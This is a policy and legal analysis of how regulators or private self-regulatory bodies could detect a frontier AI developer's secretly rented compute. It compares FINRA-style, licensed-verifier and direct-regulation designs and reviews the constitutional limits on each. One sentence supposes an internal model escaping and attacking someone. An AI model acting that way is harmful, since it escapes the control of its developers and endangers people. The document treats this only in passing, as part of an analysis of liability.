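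In August 2026 the Cato Institute proposed a version of this with several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that already works in the field. A body for hacking risks, for example, would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Decisions that compel disclosure would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after a prompt agency review. Cato argues mainly from the history of stock exchange regulation. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" while the exchanges governed themselves. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Cato expects a single powerful AI body to come under similar government control and lose the speed that justified creating it.

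Suppose the private body hears that a member trained a model on 40,000 rented chips it never reported. The body tells the agency, which orders the member to list all its compute suppliers and the named cloud provider to produce its bills, then compares the list with the bills. This works if the law lets the agency question anyone with relevant records, and if the agency acts. In 2003 FINRA's predecessor passed an anonymous warning about Allen Stanford to the SEC, but Stanford's fraud continued for more than five years.

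The law would also have to let the agency share what it found. Otherwise, officials might hold proof of the contract but be unable to show it to the body whose rules the member had broken. Only the body's independent staff should receive this evidence, because rival developers may sit on the board.

Cato's version also doesn't make clear whom the private body should ask. A hidden training run can't be classed as a hacking or biological matter until somebody has tested the resulting model. CAISI is the natural body to ask because it would set thresholds and minimum tests for all the specialised bodies, but Cato does not give it that job.

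### A supervised private body with its own powers

Thomas would give the body itself the right to inspect. Its enforcement staff could demand the compute contract from the developer during an audit, much as FINRA can under Rule 8210. Because membership would be compulsory, a developer that refused could not resign and continue operating as before.

A cloud provider would be a member of the self-regulatory body only if it also trained frontier models, as Google does. Thomas mentions no power to subpoena non-members. The supervising agency he proposes could act against members directly, but Congress would have to give it power over non-members.

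His plan for funding the body could help more than he suggests. It would charge compute providers a percentage of spending on compute, and they would pass the charge on to customers. At 0.2%, the charge on the $72 million rental would be $144,000. To collect the charge, the body would need the providers' sales figures. If the statute required providers to break these down by customer, the body could compare each developer's declared compute with what its suppliers had billed. A provider paid in shares or early access to a model could still leave the deal out, unless the law put a value on such payments.

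Nguyen and colleagues think an industry-funded body could work, but want Congress to settle several things first. They want guaranteed access to models instead of permission for one release at a time. They would not let AI companies fund the writing of safety specifications, though industry could pay for shared testing equipment. They also worry about "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire interests that diverge from the public's.

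Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Each new governor would need majority support from both groups. This rule would keep out people the industry does not respect, but it would also let developers block a candidate known for demanding investigations. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but could not impose one.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy would narrow the body's role. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), he argues that a private body should test models, investigate failures and recommend action, while a federal supervisor reviews serious sanctions before they take effect. Members would not control the threshold for joining, because a handful of companies could use it against newcomers. Congress would have to renew the scheme after five years.

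Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is more skeptical of the self-regulatory model. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but says they cannot replace public oversight. In *Fear Itself* (2026), Wilkins, his colleague at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, rejects industry self-regulation as the answer and wants workers and civil society involved in decisions about AI safety. FINRA's failures support Steele's caution, but the SEC also missed Madoff's fraud despite having subpoena power.

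### Licensed private verifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes letting several private bodies compete. A government commission would license them to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused their models. If a private body was negligent, the commission could cancel its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

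A certified developer would presumably have to show its auditor the compute contract if asked, and could lose its certificate for refusing, but the auditor could not question the cloud provider. The commission could investigate certified developers as well as the private bodies, so Congress could let it demand their records. It would have no authority over a developer that never took part.

The legal protection gives a developer little reason to disclose an internal model. Ball limits it to harm from customers' misuse, and a model kept inside the company has no customers. If that model escaped and attacked someone, the developer would be liable with or without a certificate. A company that hid a training run for an internal model would therefore risk its certificate but give up almost no legal protection for that model.

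Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their system, developers must choose a licensed private regulator but can switch to another. Developers can't simply opt out, but one with a secret contract could still look for the regulator that asks the fewest questions about compute. The government would need to compare regulators' audits to notice this. Thomas argues that officials would then have to run their own tests, duplicating the work they had delegated.

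Private bodies may well develop better methods than an agency could, and Winter and Bullock support limited schemes of private regulation. They also point out that Ball, Hadfield and Clark all rely on a competent government office to license the private regulators. That office needs its own information-gathering powers, or it can learn only what the bodies it licenses choose to report.

### Direct regulation

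Under direct regulation, a public agency sets the rules and checks compliance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants a regulator like the FAA and mandatory testing for four kinds of danger, but leaves open whether officials or authorised private evaluators should do the testing.

Anthropic's detailed framework gives outsiders less access to records than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could expect reasonable answers to relevant questions. The agency could request detailed documents about security, including that of training infrastructure, which might reveal the rented site because a developer has to protect a model wherever it trains it. The framework would also penalise misleading statements about compliance, with fines that rise with global revenue. But its obligations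 on developers include no general power to demand records, and no such power over cloud providers, whereas the FAA has both kinds of power.

ARI proposes a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to examine each developer's safety practices from the start. An incident report or a tip from an employee could trigger an extra examination. Private verifiers could take over some of the work later, but developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and the government would always conduct some examinations itself.

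One of ARI's reporting duties would make a secret contract risky even if nobody asked about it. Developers would report every quarter how much of their compute went to AI systems doing AI research on their own. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, of which 30,000 do this work, and reports a share of 30%. If the 40,000 hidden chips do it too, the true share is

(30,000 + 40,000) ÷ (100,000 + 40,000) = 50%

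An examiner who found a single invoice from the cloud provider could show that the figure was false without proving that the hidden model was dangerous. The developer would face a penalty for knowingly making a false statement or for failing to keep the records. ARI does not say that examiners could order the cloud provider to hand over the invoice.

| Design | Who can demand the contract from the developer | Who can demand records from the cloud provider | Does it cover a developer that wants no part in it? |
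|---|---|---|---|
| Agency investigates for a private body | The agency | The agency, if the law covers outsiders | Yes, if the law does |
| Supervised body (Thomas) | The body's enforcement staff | Nobody, unless Congress gives the supervisor a subpoena | Yes, above the threshold |
| Licensed verifiers (Ball) | The verifier, and possibly the commission | Nobody | No |
| Direct regulation (Anthropic) | The evaluator by asking questions; the agency for security documents | Nobody | Yes, above the threshold |
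| Direct regulation (ARI) | Government examiners | Nobody named | Yes, above the threshold |

A statute could easily close the gap over cloud providers, and closing it matters more than choosing between a public and a private inspector. An agency should hold the power to demand information from outsiders such as cloud providers, because they have not joined the private body and have no vote in it. The private body could still inspect its own members' records, which would spare the agency routine questions. Congress set up the PCAOB in roughly this way, and none of the AI proposals described here copies that arrangement in full.

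### Information powers before rules

Winter and Bullock want governments to gain information-gathering powers before deciding what AI developers may build or release. They argue that nobody can yet predict which risks will matter most, and that early rules often regulate the wrong things. For example, Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made the law almost irrelevant. But hiring experts and learning to handle secrets takes years, so a government that waits for certainty will be unprepared when it has to act.

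They would begin with public safety disclosures and confidential reports to a federal agency, then add audits. They also want to protect employees who warn an agency about a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law, as a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would do. Bullock (2026) put whistleblower protections and reporting duties "at the top of the list" of steps that would improve security without slowing innovation much. Bullock and Winter estimated that the abandoned Commerce rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of compiling the email, but the burden would still have been trivial.

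Amodei held a similar view until recently. He writes that disclosure was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when the risks were vague, and that models able to find serious security flaws have since made binding rules necessary. An agency with information powers alone might learn that a developer had cut its safety testing from six months to six days, but it would have no rule to enforce and could only warn Congress or the public.

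Still, it seems unwise to delay the information powers until Congress agrees on everything else. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock, and a dispute over who may block a release could hold up a package for years. A short law on information would give the people writing later rules better evidence and let officials check some of the promises developers have already made.

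To uncover a secret contract, such a law would need reports from cloud providers as well as developers. A legal duty would cover every provider in the country, including those that would never sign an agreement with a private body. If each had to report customers that used more than a million chip-hours in a quarter, a developer would have to split the 28.8 million chip-hours of the hidden run among at least 29 providers to avoid being reported. At $2.50 an hour, a million chip-hours costs $2.5 million, so the reports would also include banks, drug companies and others that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The agency would have to keep their data confidential and discard what it did not need. Developers training on their own chips, or renting from a provider with no business in the United States, would not appear in the reports.

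## What legal limits apply when a private body is given compulsory powers?

A private body that used a law to demand records from cloud providers would raise several constitutional problems that a government agency collecting the same records would mostly avoid. American courts let private bodies use government power only under a government agency's supervision, a doctrine called private nondelegation. But the more closely officials direct a private body, the more likely courts are to treat it as part of the government, in which case it must respect the constitutional limits on officials, including the privilege against self-incrimination.

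A body that relies only on its membership contract avoids most of these problems, because it uses no government power when members hand over training records they agreed to provide. But the contract does not bind non-members, such as the cloud provider in the earlier example that rented out 40,000 chips for a hidden training run.

### Private nondelegation

The leading early cases concerned coal. In 1935 Congress let the larger coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, set wages and hours that bound every other mine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down the law, calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some producers regulate their competitors. In 1937 Congress instead let producers propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co.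 v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers only assisted the commission. In *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, drew from these cases the principle that an agency must keep the final say.

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises service in poor and rural areas, and a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimate what they owe. The Court upheld this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect.

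An AI body could safely do comparable work, such as adding up the chip-hours in reports that an agency had collected. Choosing which developer to investigate and whose records to demand involves far more discretion. The doctrine also covers rules. If Congress made standards written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic binding on Meta, and no agency could change them, the law would look much like the one the Court struck down in 1936.

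### The horseracing authority

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to regulate doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing under FTC supervision. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register and agree to cooperate with its investigations. The Authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and sue in federal court. A private AI body would need a similar subpoena power to get bills from a cloud provider.

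The Authority uses its powers often. Its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, according to *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In one case, private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that the Authority had banned two weeks earlier. The veterinarian had bought it before the ban and forgotten about it. The Authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month suspension, and the FTC declined to review the decision.

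Racing groups and several states have challenged the Act since 2021.

| Date | Who acted | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | The Act is unconstitutional, because the FTC cannot overrule the Authority's policy choices |
| December 2022 | Congress | The FTC may cancel, change or add to the Authority's rules |
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit | The amended Act is valid |
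| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | The Authority's rulemaking is now valid, but its enforcement powers are not |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Both are valid |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | All three appeals courts must reconsider in light of Consumers' Research |
| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | The Act is still valid |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | The enforcement powers are still invalid |

The courts now agree about rulemaking but disagree about investigations. The FTC can overturn a penalty, but the Fifth Circuit objected that by then the Authority has already opened an investigation, taken records and searched premises without anyone's permission. The court compared the scheme to a city letting car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards.

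The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC has enough control because it could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before using its powers. The Authority itself proposed such a rule for subpoenas and lawsuits in September 2025. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress gave these powers to the Authority, and an agency cannot reassign them by rule.

Part of the disagreement is procedural. The challengers attacked the Act as a whole, so the Sixth Circuit required them to show that it could never operate validly. They could not, because some cases need no subpoena, such as when a jockey is filmed whipping a horse too often. A company can still contest a particular subpoena later, so the ruling is a weaker endorsement of private subpoena powers than it first appears.

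The SEC has much more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, issue its own subpoenas, withdraw FINRA's recognition and remove its directors for cause, while the FTC has no equivalent powers. The Fifth Circuit relied on this difference but took no position on whether FINRA is constitutional.

Congress could satisfy both courts by requiring in the statute that the supervising agency approve an AI body's subpoenas. The body would draft a subpoena for the cloud provider's bills, and the agency would approve, narrow or reject it before anyone had to answer. The agency would also need the power to investigate on its own. The PCAOB, the audit regulator, similarly asks the SEC for subpoenas. The approval step need add only a few days.

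The law may change soon. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that the losing states in the Kentucky case have asked the Supreme Court to hear it, and that the Fifth Circuit suspended its own ruling, so the Authority continues to operate in most places. In July the Authority was also planning to ask the Supreme Court to review the Texas ruling.

### Expelling a member before the supervisor reviews the case

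Expulsion raises a separate problem when the law makes membership compulsory. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, for overcharging customers and misusing their money. After Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA accused it of disobeying an order to stop the misconduct and began a fast procedure that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case.

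In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. All three judges agreed on this, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*, a law firm summary, explains that federal law turns FINRA's membership decisions into legal bans on trading, so a private body would have closed the firm without government review. The court found only that Alpine was likely to win this argument, and did not decide whether FINRA's structure is constitutional.

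The majority let the rest of the case continue because the SEC could reverse lesser penalties later. "Censures can be rescinded, fines can be returned," it wrote, as quoted in Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, objecting that no government official oversees FINRA's enforcement while it is happening.

If Congress required frontier developers to join an AI body, the body could not safely expel a developer for withholding training records until the supervisor had reviewed the decision. The developer might keep selling its model during the review, so the law should give the supervisor a deadline of perhaps two weeks. Even a temporary suspension could do harm that is hard to reverse, because the company could not recover a missed launch.

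The Alpine ruling would not stop the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI from expelling a member immediately, because the developer could go on training and selling models without membership. The ruling does not affect the cloud provider, which has no membership to lose.

### When a private investigator counts as the government

The Constitution mostly restrains the government, so an investigator for a private body can do things that an official cannot. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. In Spevack v. Klein (1967), the Supreme Court held that a state could not disbar a lawyer for relying on this privilege, but FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, can bar a broker from the industry for the same refusal.

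Courts allow this because they regard FINRA as private. In Desiderio v. National Association of Securities Dealers (1999), the appeals court in New York noted that FINRA's predecessor received no government funding and that the government did not appoint its board. The court held that extensive regulation by the SEC did not make it a government body.

The legal limits can change if the private body works for prosecutors. In D.L. Cromwell Investments v. NASD Regulation (2002), brokers argued that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, was demanding their testimony to help a criminal investigation. They lost because the court found that NASD was pursuing its own inquiry. In another case, NASD barred the technology banker Frank Quattrone for refusing to testify while the federal government was investigating him. The SEC overturned the bar in 2006 because he had not had a proper chance to show that NASD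 and the government had acted jointly.

In one of the LIBOR cases, a judge ruled in 2019 that the government had in effect compelled the answers that the Deutsche Bank trader Gavin Black gave to the bank's lawyers. Federal agencies had largely left the investigation of the bank to those lawyers, and Black would have lost his job if he had refused an interview. His conviction stood at that stage because prosecutors had not used his answers.

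An AI body could therefore question an engineer about the hidden training run and later share the transcript with prosecutors. If prosecutors chose the questions or asked the body to conduct the interview, the engineer could argue that the government had compelled the answers.

Congress can try to keep a body private by saying so in the law, as it did for the U.S. Center for SafeSport, which investigates abuse in Olympic sports and has declared more than 2,200 people ineligible to take part. Three equestrian trainers argued that SafeSport had violated their constitutional rights by sanctioning them without a prior hearing. In *Navarro v. United States Center for SafeSport* (2026), the Fourth Circuit rejected their claim, holding that SafeSport is not a state actor. The court also found that it had no jurisdiction to consider private nondelegation. The judges noted that SafeSport's authority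 covers only people who choose to join sports organisations, according to Courthouse News' *Fourth Circuit affirms SafeSport's role as Olympic watchdog*. This reasoning would be weaker for an AI body with compulsory membership, though brokers have little choice about joining FINRA either.

Supervision strict enough to satisfy the Fifth Circuit could also make the body lose its private status. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules encouraged the tests and gave the government access to the results. If an agency approved every subpoena an AI body issued, a court would probably treat each one as the agency's own act. The Sixth Circuit left open whether the Fourth and Fifth Amendments already limit the horseracing authority.

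If an AI self-regulatory body were treated as part of the government, it would have little more difficulty getting company records. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so neither a developer nor a cloud provider could use it to withhold training logs or bills, whoever asked for them. Interviews would be harder, because an engineer could stay silent and the body could not bar the engineer from the industry for doing so.

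### Limits on demands for business records

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, places few limits on demands for business records. Under United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), an agency's demand must fall within its legal authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. The agency doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing and may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

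Someone who receives a compulsory demand for information must usually have a chance to object before facing a penalty. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because hotels could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The Court has made exceptions for only a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, and AI is not among them.

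This means a body with statutory powers could not use the contract term suggested earlier, under which a member automatically loses its seal after ten days and argues about confidentiality later. The developer could ask a judge to narrow the demand first. A voluntary body that enforces only its contract could still use the term.

A subpoena to the cloud provider should cover specific records, such as the bills and usage totals of any customer that used more than a million chip-hours in a named quarter. The developer would have difficulty blocking it, because the Supreme Court held in United States v. Miller (1976) that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's own records of their accounts. The Court made an exception for mobile phone location data in 2018, but computing bills are much more like bank statements.

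A demand for everything the developer stored on the rented chips would be much easier to challenge. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts when providers may hand over the contents of customers' files. The body would do better to use the bills to prove the run took place, then demand the training logs from the developer.

### A supervisor the president can dismiss

Whoever approves these demands will probably answer to the president. In Trump v. Slaughter, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent allowing such protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains that the ruling's logic extends to the heads of other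 agencies that exercise executive power. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently and did not let President Trump dismiss one of its governors, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An agency that supervises AI investigations is much more like the FTC than a central bank.

A president could therefore dismiss an official for approving a subpoena against a friendly developer, or for rejecting one against a developer who had criticised the administration. Private directors offer some protection, because the president did not appoint them and cannot dismiss them directly. But the Fifth Circuit counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors as a sign of real supervision, so Congress would make a private body easier to defend in court by giving political appointees more control over it.

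Congress can still make abuse harder. It could require the agency to explain in writing to congressional committees why it blocked a subpoena, and let the private body make the block public. Companies already have some protection against harassment, because courts can refuse to enforce investigative demands made in bad faith. The planned Standards Authority has no supervisor for a president to influence.

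### The claim that a "FINRA for AI" is unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, objects to the whole model. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress authorize the president alone, the courts or department heads to appoint junior ones. FINRA enforces federal law, but none of its officials are appointed this way, so Morgan concludes that Congress cannot copy it for AI.

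The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim against the horseracing authority, applying a test from a 1995 case about Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Under that test, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by special law for public purposes and keeps the permanent right to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority was a Delaware corporation before Congress passed the Act, and it chooses its own directors, so they are not federal officers.

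The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the same court asked the wrong question in its 2024 ruling, which gave the same answer. Cato holds that anyone who has a continuing position and wields significant federal power is an officer, whoever employs them, because otherwise Congress could escape constitutional limits by handing government powers to private companies. The private nondelegation doctrine resolves only part of this serious argument, because supervision does not change who holds the power.

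Even so, Morgan's conclusion goes further than current law. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges in the Alpine case did not rule on the Appointments Clause. Appeals courts have also repeatedly upheld the SEC's use of private self-regulators against nondelegation challenges. Nor does the objection apply to a voluntary AI body, because its officials use no federal power when they ask a member for training records.

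Congress could also avoid the problem by letting an agency appoint the body's directors, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's. In Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010), the Supreme Court accepted this method of appointment but struck down the board members' strong protection from dismissal. An AI body designed this way could hold compulsory powers with less legal risk, but it would be part of the government for constitutional purposes, and developers could no longer choose who runs it.

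### The UK and the EU

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for giving compulsory powers to a private body. Parliament has already given the Takeover Panel such powers, and it could give an AI body the same powers over a cloud provider in Britain. Courts could still review the AI body's decisions, and the Human Rights Act 1998 would apply to its public functions.

The European Convention on Human Rights also limits what prosecutors may do with compelled answers. After the Guinness share scandal, prosecutors tried Ernest Saunders, the company's former chief executive, using answers that inspectors had compelled him to give. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this had made his trial unfair. Parliament later restricted the use of such answers, so a British inspector can often demand an explanation that a prosecutor cannot then use against the person who gave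 it.

EU law also limits delegation. In Meroni v. High Authority (1958), the EU's Court of Justice held that an EU institution may give outside bodies only clearly defined executive powers, under its supervision, and not broad policy discretion. The European Commission can therefore appoint private experts to evaluate a model under the AI Act, but it would have trouble letting a private body decide which developers to investigate. In Orkem v. Commission (1989), a competition case, the same court held that companies must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions but need not admit a violation. A similar rule would probably let the Commission demand a developer's compute contracts but not make the developer admit to hiding them.
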